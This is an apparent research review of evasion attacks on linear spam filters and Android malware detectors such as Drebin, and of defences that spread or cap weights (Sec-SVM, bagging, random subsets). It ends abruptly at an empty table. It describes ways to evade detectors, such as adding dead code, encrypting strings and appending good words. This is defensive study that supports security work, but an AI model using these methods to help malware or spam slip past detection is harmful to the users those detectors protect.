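# Evenly weighted and bounded linear detectors against sparse evasion in spam and Android malware

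## Linear detectors and the attacker who changes only a few features

A linear detector is a classifier that gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features present in a sample to a constant, and flags the sample if the total is zero or more. The spam filter SpamAssassin and the Android malware detector Drebin both use one. Linear detectors need little computation, and their decisions are easy to explain because anyone who has the weights can see which features caused a sample to be flagged. An attacker who has the weights can see this too, and can often evade detection by changing only a few features if those features have most of the weight.

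From 2009 on, researchers proposed spreading the weight over many features, or capping each weight, so that the attacker must make more changes. The proposal assumes that changing more features takes the attacker more effort, that flatter weights force the attacker to change more of them, that the detector still catches unaltered spam and malware about as well as before, and that the attacker cannot change many features with one edit.

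### From emails and apps to vectors

The designer of a spam filter turns an email into a vector by fixing a vocabulary and writing 1 for each word that occurs in the message and 0 for the rest. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses only the 200 terms that best separated spam from legitimate mail. Filters trained on large mail services can have hundreds of thousands of features, including some from the message headers.

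An Android app is an archive that includes a manifest, in which the developer declares what the app contains and needs, and the compiled code. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracts eight sets of strings from these two files without running the app.

| Source | Feature set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | android.hardware.telephony |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | SEND_SMS |
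| Manifest | App components | service names that variants of one malware family share |
| Manifest | Filtered intents (system messages the app listens for) | BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Code | Restricted API calls (calls that need a permission) | sendTextMessage |
| Code | Used permissions (requested, and needed by a call in the code) | SEND_SMS |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | getDeviceId |
| Code | Network addresses | lebar.gicp.net |

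Each distinct string becomes one binary feature. The apps that Arp and colleagues collected yielded roughly 545,000 of these Drebin features, and each app contains only a small share of them.

The score of a sample x is f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights and b is a constant. Since x holds only zeros and ones, w·x is the sum of the weights of the features present. Positive weights count towards malware and negative weights towards a benign app. Arp and colleagues listed the five features that contributed most to the score for the FakeInstaller family, which sends expensive text messages from inside repackaged popular apps: the sendSMS call (1.12), the SEND_SMS permission (0.84), the telephony hardware feature (0.57), the sendTextMessage call (0.52) and the READ_PHONE_STATE permission (0.50). Together they add 3.55 to the score.

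### How training sets the weights

Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine, which picks the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training sample and −1 for a benign one. The term inside the sum is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score has the correct sign and is at least 1 away from zero, and rises linearly as the score moves the wrong way. The squared-weight term keeps the weights small, which amounts to keeping a wide margin between the two classes and guards against overfitting. The constant C sets how much training errors count relative to the penalty on large weights.

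This objective doesn't limit any individual weight. When one permission separates many training samples, a large weight on it can reduce the hinge loss by more than it increases the squared-weight term, so training keeps it. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) kept this objective but added a lower and an upper limit on every weight. They named this variant Sec-SVM.

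### The best attack on a linear score

Sparse evasion means changing as few features of a malicious sample as possible so that the detector classifies it as harmless. It suits words and app features, which are either present or absent. An attacker targeting an image classifier may prefer a dense attack, which changes every pixel slightly.

When features are binary and the attacker knows the weights, the attacker can go through the features in descending order of absolute weight. The attacker removes a present feature if its weight is positive and the sample still works without it, and adds an absent feature if its weight is negative, stopping when the budget of changes runs out. The usable weights are those of the features that the attacker can change in the direction that lowers the score.

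Demontis and colleagues describe an attack on Android malware detectors that flips the usable features with the largest absolute weights first, but they don't prove that this lowers the score the most. It does, because flipping a usable feature lowers the score by the absolute value of its weight, whatever else the attacker flips. The total drop after k changes is therefore the sum of k absolute weights, which is greatest when they are the k largest. Suppose a spam message scores 1.2 and the largest usable weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in absolute value. Flipping the first two features brings the score to 0.1, which the filter still flags, so no two changes are enough. Flipping the third brings it to −0.2, and the message passes.

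Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, make a similar exchange argument for features that can take any value. The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because getting the same drop in score from any other feature would cost more. The attacker can flip a binary feature only once, and then has to change the next one to lower the score further.

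The proof for binary features assumes that every change takes the same effort and that the attacker can make each change without causing others. If removing an API call takes ten times the work of adding a permission, the sorted list may not give the easiest attack. If one edit flips several features at once, the number of changed features no longer measures the attacker's effort.

### Adding features and removing them

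The recipe works in feature space, the space of vectors that the detector receives. But the attacker has to produce a real email that still sells its product, or a real app that still installs and steals from its user. These real objects make up the problem space. In Android, removing a feature from a working app is much harder than adding one.

An attacker can usually add features to an app without breaking it. An extra permission in the manifest doesn't change what the app already does. In the code, the attacker can place instructions after a return statement, or write a method that no other part of the app calls. Demontis and colleagues show such a method, a few lines long, whose only effect is to add a web address to the feature vector. A defender could ignore code that the app never reaches. The attacker would then have to insert calls into running code without changing the values it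 uses, which is harder to do many times.

Removing features from a malicious app can break it. Malware that sends text messages needs permission to send them and intent filters to start it at the right moment. The attacker can rename some components, but has to make the same change throughout the code and leave the app's entry points alone. The attacker can hide strings such as network addresses by encrypting them and decrypting them at run time. To hide an API call, the attacker has to encrypt the method or class that makes it, and the decryption routine may add new suspicious calls. Android also verifies code as it runs and closes an app that passes a value of the wrong type.

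Demontis and colleagues test one attacker who can only add features and a stronger one who can also remove them from the code, but not from the manifest. In FakeInstaller, the top five features contribute 3.55 to the score. The stronger attacker can remove the two code features, which contribute 1.64, but the remaining 1.91 comes from the manifest.

The analysis so far does not cover an attacker who encrypts nearly the whole app and unpacks it at run time. Demontis and colleagues set that case aside, arguing that packing leaves traces and calls for dynamic analysis (watching the app run). Their results, like those of most work in this area, concern an attacker who wants the manipulation itself to go unnoticed.

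### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the detector's weights to build the sorted list, and attackers differ in how well they can guess those weights. In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the features, the training data and the trained weights, and sorts those weights directly. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data, so they collect other apps, train a substitute detector on them, and sort the substitute's weights.

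A mimicry attack requires even less, only the feature set and a collection of malware and benign apps. The attacker estimates each feature's weight by subtracting the share of benign apps that have it from the share of malware that has it. The attacker then adds features common in benign apps and removes features common in malware, which moves the sample closer to the benign data.

Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption. Demontis and colleagues agree that it is unlikely in practice but use it as a worst case, because an attacker who knows less should do no more damage with the same edits. This bound does not cover an attacker who can make edits more easily or make larger ones.

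### Good words in spam

Spammers used sparse evasion against live filters. Once filters had learned to associate "Viagra" with spam, senders wrote "vi@gra" instead, which removes the feature. Senders also appended words that filters had learned to associate with ordinary mail. This second method, called the good word attack, only adds features.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words the attack takes. They trained two linear filters, each with just under 290,000 features, on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004 that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. One filter was naive Bayes, which sets each weight separately, based on how much more often the feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy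 filter, a form of logistic regression, which fits all the weights together to predict the label. They set both thresholds to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. On this scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where one word could move the median message nearly two thirds of the way to the threshold.

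A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages more likely to be blocked, since spam already contained plenty of them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better. A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better still by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek first find a message that the filter barely blocks, then add dictionary words to it one at a time and keep those that let it pass. A longer procedure also ranks the good words against spammy ones and keeps those with the most weight.

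| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guessed list | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Heaviest good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Attackers could evade the more accurate filter with nine words. But with the best guessed word list, they found it slightly harder to evade than naive Bayes, so its heavy weights hurt it most when attackers could find them. Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Evading it took 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

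*Adversarial Learning* tests how close a spammer can come to the fewest possible changes using only queries. With a dictionary of 23,000 words to add or obfuscate, the median attack took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half the attacks came within 17% of the optimum, which Lowd and Meek computed using the true weights. Keeping the weights secret mostly slowed the spammer rather than stopping him. The median attack needed 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, and in 16% to 28% of runs the search never found a starting point.

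For email, the premise that an attacker's effort grows with the number of changes looks weak. Lowd and Meek regarded a thousand extra words as a significant burden, but they also noted that a spammer can hide a word list in plausible text copied from the internet. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) recounts an experiment in which Webb and colleagues mixed spam with whole portions of legitimate messages, without counting the words they added. The accuracy of four filters, including a support vector machine, fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%.

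Lowd and Meek countered their own attacks by retraining the filters on attacked messages. The attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, it returned to within about 1.5% of its original level, and was usually slightly higher. They assumed, and hoped, that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Two measures of detection

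Lowering a linear detector's threshold catches more malicious samples but also flags more benign ones. The ROC curve plots the share of malicious samples caught against the share of benign samples flagged, over all thresholds. Experiments on sparse evasion summarise this curve in two ways, usually after 0, 1, 2 and more features have been changed in each malicious sample.

The detection rate at 1% false positives is one point on the ROC curve: the share of malware caught when the threshold flags 1% of benign samples. Arp and colleagues considered 1% tolerable because the average American smartphone held 41 apps in 2012, which works out to about 0.4 false alarms per phone.

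The other measure is the area under the ROC curve up to 10% false positives, which Demontis and colleagues use for spam and malware in PDF files. It covers a range of strict thresholds instead of one. Divided by 0.1, the area equals the average detection rate over that range, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.05. A detector can do well on this average and still miss many malicious samples at 1% false positives, so a figure in one measure does not convert into the other.

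Arp and colleagues reported that Drebin caught 94% of malware when nobody was trying to evade it. They collected 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps between August 2010 and October 2012 and split them at random into training and test sets, so most malware families appeared in both. When they withheld a family from training, Drebin had difficulty detecting it, and adding ten of the family's samples to the training set raised average detection by more than 25 percent. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues cite several later studies in which the choice of data or test method biased results for Android detectors. The 94% is a baseline for familiar malware from those two years, and a newly released family could evade the same detector much more often without deliberately changing any features.

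## What weight evenness is and when it makes evasion harder

Weight evenness is how equally a linear detector's absolute weights are distributed over its features. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed making weights more even so that linear detectors would be harder to evade. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) explain that even an attacker who doesn't know the weights can often guess which features have the largest absolute weights, because those features best separate malicious from legitimate samples. Kolcz and Teo therefore wanted the designer to limit those weights and give weaker features more influence.

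Concern about heavily weighted features predates this proposal. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis warned against giving too much weight to any single feature, because a sensor may fail or the data may change after training. But they called spreading the weight evenly a "very generic" strategy, since it ignores the task at hand, and instead trained a support vector machine to withstand feature deletion.

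### Four premises

The case for even weights needs four premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's cost grows with the number of changed features | Attackers who change fifty features with about as little effort as five |
| Flatter weights raise the number of features the attacker must change | A flatter detector that attackers evade with no more changes than before, at the same false positive rate |
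| Detection without an attack hardly suffers | A flatter detector that misses clearly more unaltered spam or malware, at the same false positive rate |
| The attacker can change features only one at a time | One edit to an email or app that changes many features at once |

Demontis and colleagues rely on all four in their case for Sec-SVM. For example, they argue that an attacker who has to change many features may not be able to do so without breaking the malware. This is plausible for removing API calls but much less so for adding permissions.

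They also assume that the attacker can add each feature independently of the others. This lets the attacker pick any combination of features, but it also requires a separate change for each one. The assumption therefore leaves out an attacker who pastes in a block of code from a harmless app and gains all its features at once.

Biggio and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy on unaltered samples, because the designer deliberately gives less weight to the most informative features. Whether detection "hardly suffers" depends on how much loss the designer will accept. If the detection rate at 1% false positives falls by four percentage points, from 94% to 90%, the share of malware the detector misses rises by two thirds, from 6% to 10%.

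### Two measures of evenness

To measure evenness, Kolcz and Teo sort the n weights by absolute value, from the heaviest down. F(k) is then the share of the total absolute weight that the k heaviest features hold:

F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The constant b plays no part, since it belongs to no feature. If all weights are equal, F(k) = k/n and the curve climbs in a straight line. If one feature has all the weight, F(k) = 1 from the start. Biggio and colleagues condense the curve into one number:

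E₁ = 2/(n − 1) × (n − [F(1) + … + F(n)]).

This gives 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis and colleagues use a simpler ratio, the sum of the absolute weights divided by n times the largest:

E₂ = (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / (n × |w₍₁₎|).

It is also 1 for equal weights, but its lowest value is 1/n instead of 0.

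In a detector with the weights 3, 1, 0 and 0, the heaviest feature has 3 of the 4 units of weight, so F(1) = 0.75, and F(2), F(3) and F(4) are all 1. These four values add up to 3.75, so E₁ = 2/3 × (4 − 3.75) = 0.17. The ratio gives E₂ = 4/(4 × 3) = 0.33. With four equal weights, F(1) to F(4) are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so E₁ = 2/3 × (4 − 2.5) = 1, and E₂ is also 1.

Both measures depend on how many features the designer counts. Adding four features of weight zero to four equal weights lowers E₁ from 1 to 0.43 and E₂ from 1 to 0.5, although changing features with no weight doesn't help the attacker. This matters for Drebin, where most features have little or no weight. Demontis and colleagues extracted more than a million Drebin features and kept the 10,000 that best separated the classes. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to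 Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) computed evenness from only 1,000 values per sample. An evenness of 0.6 in one set-up therefore can't be compared with 0.6 in another.

### How far one change can lower the score

The link between weights and evasion is a short inequality, which Demontis and colleagues derive in their paper on Sec-SVM. Suppose the attacker turns x into x′ by changing K binary features. As with the sorted list of weights, the score falls by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Dividing by K gives a limit on the average fall per changed feature:

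(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|.

The second step follows because the average of the K largest weights can't exceed the largest one. The largest absolute weight, called the infinity norm of w, limits how much the attacker can gain per change, whichever features they choose.

To evade the detector, the attacker must lower the score by more than f(x), so that it falls below zero. That takes more than f(x) / |w₍₁₎| changes. If the designer has moved the threshold away from zero, for instance to hold false positives at 1%, f(x) in this formula stands for the distance between the sample's score and the threshold.

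For a fixed total absolute weight, the largest weight is smallest when all weights are equal. The largest weight is the total divided by n × E₂, so doubling E₂ at the same total halves the largest weight and doubles the lower limit on the number of changes. F(k) multiplied by the total absolute weight is the most that k changes can take off the score, if the attacker can use the k heaviest features.

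The inequality holds only if each feature can change by a limited amount. A binary feature can change by at most 1. If features can take any real value, an attacker can push the score below zero by changing a single feature far enough, even one with a small nonzero weight. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) studies attackers who may change up to k features by any amount, and notes that every piecewise linear classifier fails against them. Counts fall between these cases, since an attacker can insert the same keyword into a PDF file many times. In their PDF malware experiments, Demontis and colleagues capped each count at the highest value in the training data.

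The inequality also treats all changes as equally costly. If each feature has its own cost, as in Lowd and Meek's analysis, the score falls by at most the largest ratio of absolute weight to cost for each unit of cost. The designer should then even out these ratios instead of the weights.

### Counting the changes

The inequality gives a lower bound on the number of changes, and the attacker may need more. The exact number comes from subtracting the usable weights from the score one by one, heaviest first. Suppose a malware sample scores 3 and its usable weights are 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in absolute value. A designer then caps all weights at 0.5, and the sample has many usable features at that weight.

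| Detector | Score before the attack | Score after each change | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable weights 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2 |
| Every usable weight 0.5, same score | 3 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 7 |
| Every usable weight 0.5, lower score | 1.2 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 | 3 |

If the cap leaves the sample's score at 3, the attacker needs seven changes instead of two, because six bring the score to exactly zero, which the detector still flags. But the cap also limits the weights that made the sample look malicious, so it can lower the score. At a score of 1.2, the attacker needs three changes, and at 0.9 only two, the same number as without the cap.

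Capping the weights can lower a malware sample's score. The five largest contributions from Drebin's FakeInstaller features add up to 3.55, but would add up to at most 2.5 if each weight were capped at 0.5. Training may make up some of the difference by raising other weights or the constant, but it need not make up all of it, since the hinge loss is already zero for a malware sample that scores 1. The scores of benign apps may fall too, in which case the designer can lower the threshold without flagging more of them. A fair comparison therefore sets both detectors to the same false positive rate and measures how far malware scores exceed each threshold.

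Evenness does not always predict which of two detectors is harder to evade, even when both have the same total weight and give the sample the same score. Suppose one detector has the weights 4, 2, 2 and 2, another has 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the attacker can use all four features. Both totals are 10 and E₁ is 0.8 for both, but E₂ is 0.63 for the first and 0.83 for the second. If the constant puts the sample's score at 3.5, the first detector takes one change to evade and the second takes two. If the constant puts it at 8.5, the first takes four changes and the second takes three, so the detector with the lower E₂ is harder to evade.

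The number of changes needed for evasion thus depends on both the sample's score and the weights the attacker can use. Evenness leaves out the score and counts all weights, including those the attacker can't use. Two published results fit this. Biggio and colleagues found a case in which averaging support vector machines made a spam filter's weights slightly more even but didn't make the filter harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged that E₂ ranked some detectors in the wrong order when the attacker could only add keywords to PDF files.

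Designers can also change robustness by penalizing one kind of classification error more heavily than the other in training. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) used both this method and a suitable penalty on the weights to improve the security of linear detectors against evasion.

Another drawback of flatter weights is that an attacker has less need to know them. In the uneven detector above, an attacker who picks two of the three usable features at random succeeds with only one of the three possible pairs, the one weighted 2.5 and 1.0. With every usable weight at 0.5, any seven usable features are enough. Demontis and colleagues note that in the limiting case of equal weights, an attacker could choose features at random and lower the score just as much. Flatter weights therefore force an informed attacker to change more features, but the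 defender loses the advantage that uneven weights gave against an attacker who had to guess.

### Scale, and differences between samples

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number doesn't affect evasion. If the designer multiplies the uneven detector by ten, the sample scores 30 and the usable weights are 25, 10 and 5, so two changes still evade it. Both evenness measures also stay the same, because the factor cancels out. But the largest weight is ten times higher, so it is informative about robustness only when compared with the scores of the samples that the attacker wants to get through.

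Demontis and colleagues compare their detectors by the largest absolute weight, which averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in the standard support vector machine. The largest drop in score that one change to an app could cause was therefore about a fifth as large in Sec-SVM. They treat an equal drop in score as an equal chance of evasion, which holds only if malware lies about equally far above the threshold in both detectors. In their perfect-knowledge attack, fifteen changes reduced Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, while two were enough for the standard machine. Sec-SVM thus required 7.5 times as many changes, more than the roughly fivefold difference in largest weights.

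A linear detector also uses the same weights for every sample, so their evenness can't explain why some malware needs more changes than other malware. Melis and colleagues therefore computed E₁ and E₂ separately for each sample, using only the weights of the features present in it. They then attacked the detectors by adding features to the samples. Their measure of robustness increases as the detector's loss on the attacked sample decreases, and is averaged over different numbers of added features.

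For a standard linear support vector machine on the original Drebin apps, the correlation between a sample's evenness and this value was 0.62 with E₁ and 0.71 with E₂. For ridge regression, another way to train a linear detector, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.10, respectively, on apps from 2014 to 2016. Melis and colleagues concluded that per-sample evenness is a useful guide to robustness, while the weights alone are not. The weak results for ridge regression suggest that its usefulness depends on the training method and the data.

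Two malware samples show how rough the link between evenness and difficulty of evasion can be. Against Sec-SVM, a FakeInstaller app had an E₁ of 0.73 and an E₂ of 0.66. A Plankton app was less even, at 0.63 and 0.53, yet the attacker had to add 39 features to it to evade detection, compared with 31 for the FakeInstaller app.

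## Spreading weight in spam filters by reweighting and averaging

### Training against deleted words

Before Kolcz and Teo proposed more even weights, Globerson and Roweis had trained a support vector machine to withstand the deletion of up to K features from each sample. They kept the penalty on squared weights but measured the hinge loss after the most damaging deletion:

½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ).

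Here sᵢ is how much the K most helpful features contribute to classifying sample i correctly. In a spam email, these are the K words present with the largest positive weights. The email incurs no loss only if it would still score at least 1 without them.

Suppose K is 1 and the constant is −0.8. A spam email contains four words with weights 2.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so it scores 2.0 and its ordinary hinge loss is zero. Without the heaviest word it would score 0, so its loss under the new objective is 1. If each word had a weight of 0.7, the email would still score 2.0, but deleting one word would lower the score only to 1.3, so the loss would be zero under both objectives.

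The new objective penalises a heavy weight no more than standard training does if the rest of the email is suspicious enough. An email containing a word weighted 2.0 incurs no loss if it scores at least 1 without that word. The objective therefore depends on the email's score, which the evenness measures leave out.

Finding the best weights is a quadratic program that standard software can solve, but the program has one variable for every pair of training sample and feature. Globerson and Roweis considered this feasible for about a thousand samples with about a thousand features. The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek trained would have needed 145 billion variables. *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) describes a later version that solves the problem faster by using online optimisation. Globerson and Roweis developed this version with Alex Smola and Choon-Hui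 Teo, the co-author of the 2009 proposal for even weights.

Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker attacker, who must delete the same K words from every email. This case was harder to compute because they knew of no efficient way to find the most damaging set of words. With 57 words and K = 10, the designer would have to check 43 billion sets.

In an artificial test with one dominant feature among twenty, the standard machine's error rate rose as that feature went missing more often, while the new machine's stayed roughly constant. For spam, Globerson and Roweis used SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox with 185 features. They trained on only 50 emails and tested on 300. On SpamBase, the new filter made fewer errors than the standard one even with no features missing, perhaps because the standard one overfitted the small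 training set. On the private mailbox, the new filter made fewer errors with up to 20 features missing. Beyond that, both filters did no better than one that labels every email as legitimate.

These experiments don't show how the filter would fare against an attacker who picks the words with the largest weights, because Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random, as in their experiments on handwritten digits. They also chose K using 200 further emails with the same number of features missing as in the test, a number that a defender wouldn't know in advance.

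Training against deletion also does not account for the good word attack, which only adds words. It protects legitimate emails from losing the words that most strongly mark them as legitimate, but spammers have no reason to remove those words.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that deleting selected words significantly reduced the accuracy of newer, neural filters, and that replacing those words with strings the filter didn't recognise reduced it further. With two of the word-selection methods, however, false positives increased much more than missed spam, and false positives are of little use to a spammer.

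### Rescaling features and averaging classifiers

Kolcz and Teo presented their proposal in July 2009 at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam in Mountain View, California. They didn't tie it to one attack. Flatter weights limit the effect of both adding a good word and deleting a spammy one.

A designer can shift weight away from strong features by scaling them down before training. Suppose a very indicative word is recorded as 0.5 instead of 1 when it occurs. Its weight must then double for it to contribute as much to the score as before, which quadruples its squared-weight penalty. The trained filter therefore relies less on that word and more on others that indicate the same class. The designer needs a rule for choosing which features to shrink and by how much, and shrinking them too far discards useful evidence.

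Averaging avoids the need to decide which features are too strong. As Biggio and colleagues describe this part of Kolcz and Teo's proposal, the designer trains L linear classifiers on the same emails with the same learning algorithm. Each classifier receives a different random subset of the features, with all the others set to zero. The weight of feature j in the final filter is the average of its weights in the L classifiers:

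wⱼ = (wⱼ⁽¹⁾ + … + wⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾) / L.

A classifier that didn't receive feature j adds zero to this sum. Averaging produces a single linear detector with one weight per feature, so it slows training but not filtering.

Kolcz and Teo took the method from earlier work on training sets that don't represent the data a classifier is later used on. They reasoned that strong and weak features would often be in different subsets, so the weak ones would "not be overwhelmed by the highly indicative ones". Suppose a single filter gives one strong word a weight of 3 and each of ten weaker words a weight of 0.2. A classifier trained without the strong word has to rely on the weaker ones, so it gives each a weight of 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the weaker words don't affect each other's weights and that each word has an even chance of being in each subset.

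The strong word's average weight is then 1.5. Each weaker word has a weight of 0.2 in the quarter of the classifiers where it appears with the strong word, 1 in the quarter where it appears without it, and 0 in the half where it is missing, so its average weight is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.3. A spammer could lower the single filter's score by 3 by deleting the strong word. After averaging, the spammer has to delete the strong word and five weaker ones to get the same drop.

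Averaging can also make weights less even, because a feature that no subset includes gets a weight of zero. With five classifiers and 30% of the features in each, about 17% of the features (0.7⁵) get a zero weight this way. With twenty classifiers, fewer than 0.1% do.

Biggio and colleagues wrote that the case for averaging rested on intuition and some experimental results. Averaging doesn't limit any weight, so it can't guarantee that an attacker will need a minimum number of changes. Demontis and colleagues later described the earlier methods for evening out weights as heuristic, and derived their own from a limit on how far one change can move the score.

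### Bagging and random subsets on TREC 2007

Biggio and colleagues pointed out that averaging is very similar to the random subspace method, which designers already used to make classifiers more accurate. They wanted to know whether bagging, a related method, would also even out the weights. In bagging, each classifier uses all the features but trains on a different sample of the training emails. Each sample is drawn at random with replacement, so some emails appear several times and others not at all. A very indicative word may get less weight in classifiers whose samples lack many of the emails that contain it. Biggio and colleagues offered this only as an intuition because they found the effect on the weights hard to derive mathematically.

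Other researchers had argued that an ensemble is harder to evade because the attacker has to get past several classifiers. Biggio and colleagues questioned this, citing evidence that an impostor can fool a biometric system that combines several traits by faking just one. The argument doesn't apply to averaged linear classifiers, because averaging them produces a single linear detector. Any gain in robustness has to come from that detector's averaged weights and constant.

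Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, had already tried both methods on spam filters in a shorter study. Their larger study used the TREC 2007 corpus of 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007, of which 50,199 are spam. They trained their filters on the first 20,000 emails in chronological order and tested them on the next 20,000. They used the 20,000 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail as features. They trained two kinds of linear filter, logistic regression and a support vector machine, and built ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 classifiers of each kind. With random subsets, each classifier used 30%, 50% or 80% of the words. With bagging, each was trained on a sample 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set. They repeated the experiment five times for each ensemble and averaged the results.

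The table gives the evenness E₁ and the average detection rate over false positive rates up to 10%, without an attack. Each ensemble listed has ten classifiers.

| Filter | Evenness | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.309 | 99.4% |
| Logistic regression, random subsets of 50% | 0.330 | 99.6% |
| Logistic regression, bagging with 50% samples | 0.338 | 99.6% |
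| Support vector machine, single | 0.233 | 99.3% |
| Support vector machine, random subsets of 50% | 0.239 | 99.3% |
| Support vector machine, bagging with 50% samples | 0.263 | 99.7% |

Only one of the 36 ensembles detected less spam than the single filter of its kind, by 0.1 percentage points. But the filters had an easy task, and the weights became only slightly more even. Bagging reached an evenness of at most 0.346 for logistic regression and 0.274 for the support vector machine.

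When the ensemble was small and each classifier received few words, random subsets made the weights less even. With five classifiers that each received 30% of the words, evenness fell to 0.258 for logistic regression and 0.192 for the support vector machine. Much of this drop is probably due to words that no classifier received, which therefore had no weight.

### Three levels of attacker knowledge

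Spammers had written the spam in the corpus to get past other filters, so it couldn't be used to measure how well these filters resist evasion. Biggio and colleagues therefore simulated attacks by changing features in the vectors of the test spam. In the worst case, the attacker has perfect knowledge and follows the list of words sorted by weight. The researchers swapped 10,000 random pairs of words in that list to simulate partial knowledge, and shuffled the whole list to simulate an attacker who doesn't know which words matter most.

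In all three attacks, the attacker changes a word only if that lowers the score, so even the attacker with the shuffled list knows whether each word counts towards spam or legitimate mail. A spammer who knew nothing about the filter would do worse, as Lowd and Meek found with random dictionary words.

For logistic regression, fewer than 20 changed words brought the average detection rate down to 80% in the worst case. The same drop took more than 60 words with partial knowledge and more than 400 with the shuffled list. These figures hold for both the single filter and its ensembles, so the attacker's knowledge mattered far more than how the designer combined the classifiers. The partial-knowledge attack may also be stronger than one would expect from 10,000 swaps, because about 37% of the words would have kept their place in the list if the researchers drew the pairs independently.

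Within these ranges, bagging always made both kinds of filter harder to evade in the worst case. Random subsets helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of five classifiers. They never helped the support vector machine, although many of the ensembles had slightly more even weights than the single machine.

Evenness can't explain this exception. With twenty classifiers and 30% of the words in each, random subsets raised the support vector machine's evenness from 0.233 to 0.251 but didn't make it more robust. Bagging with five classifiers and full-sized samples gave almost the same evenness, 0.252, and did make it more robust. The bagged ensemble also detected more unaltered spam, 99.5% on average against 99.2%. It may have scored spam further above the threshold, which would have forced the attacker to lower the score by more, but confirming this would require the scores of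 individual emails.

Biggio and colleagues tested the weaker attacks only on the ensembles shown in the table. Bagging and random subsets both made logistic regression slightly more robust. Bagging also helped the support vector machine against both weaker attacks, but random subsets helped it only against the attacker with the shuffled list.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) reports a later test on the same corpus, with 1,000 words and only 1,000 training emails. Of the classifiers compared, only InvarSVM and RNashSVM, two variants of the support vector machine (SVM), were more secure than the standard SVM. The paper attributes this to their more uniform weights, which forced the attacker to change more words.

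On TREC 2007, the filters gave modest protection against a spammer who knows the weights. Evasion took fewer than 20 words, which is little work for someone who can paste in text, and averaging didn't help enough to change that.

### SpamAssassin's hand-tuned weights

SpamAssassin's linear detector applies several hundred yes-or-no tests to each email and uses the results as its features. A test may look for a typical spam word or a malformed header such as bulk-mailing software produces. SpamAssassin's developers get the default weights by training a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, and then adjusting the result by hand, because they don't consider learned weights reliable enough. Biggio and colleagues could therefore compare weights that experts had adjusted for robustness with weights taken directly from a learning algorithm.

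They used SpamAssassin 3.2.5, again with the TREC 2007 corpus. About half of its tests never came out positive on these emails, which left 549 as features. Nine of these depend on a text classifier built into SpamAssassin. The researchers trained this classifier on the first 10,000 emails, learned the weights of the 549 tests from the next 20,000, and measured performance on the 20,000 after that.

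| Weights | Evenness | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
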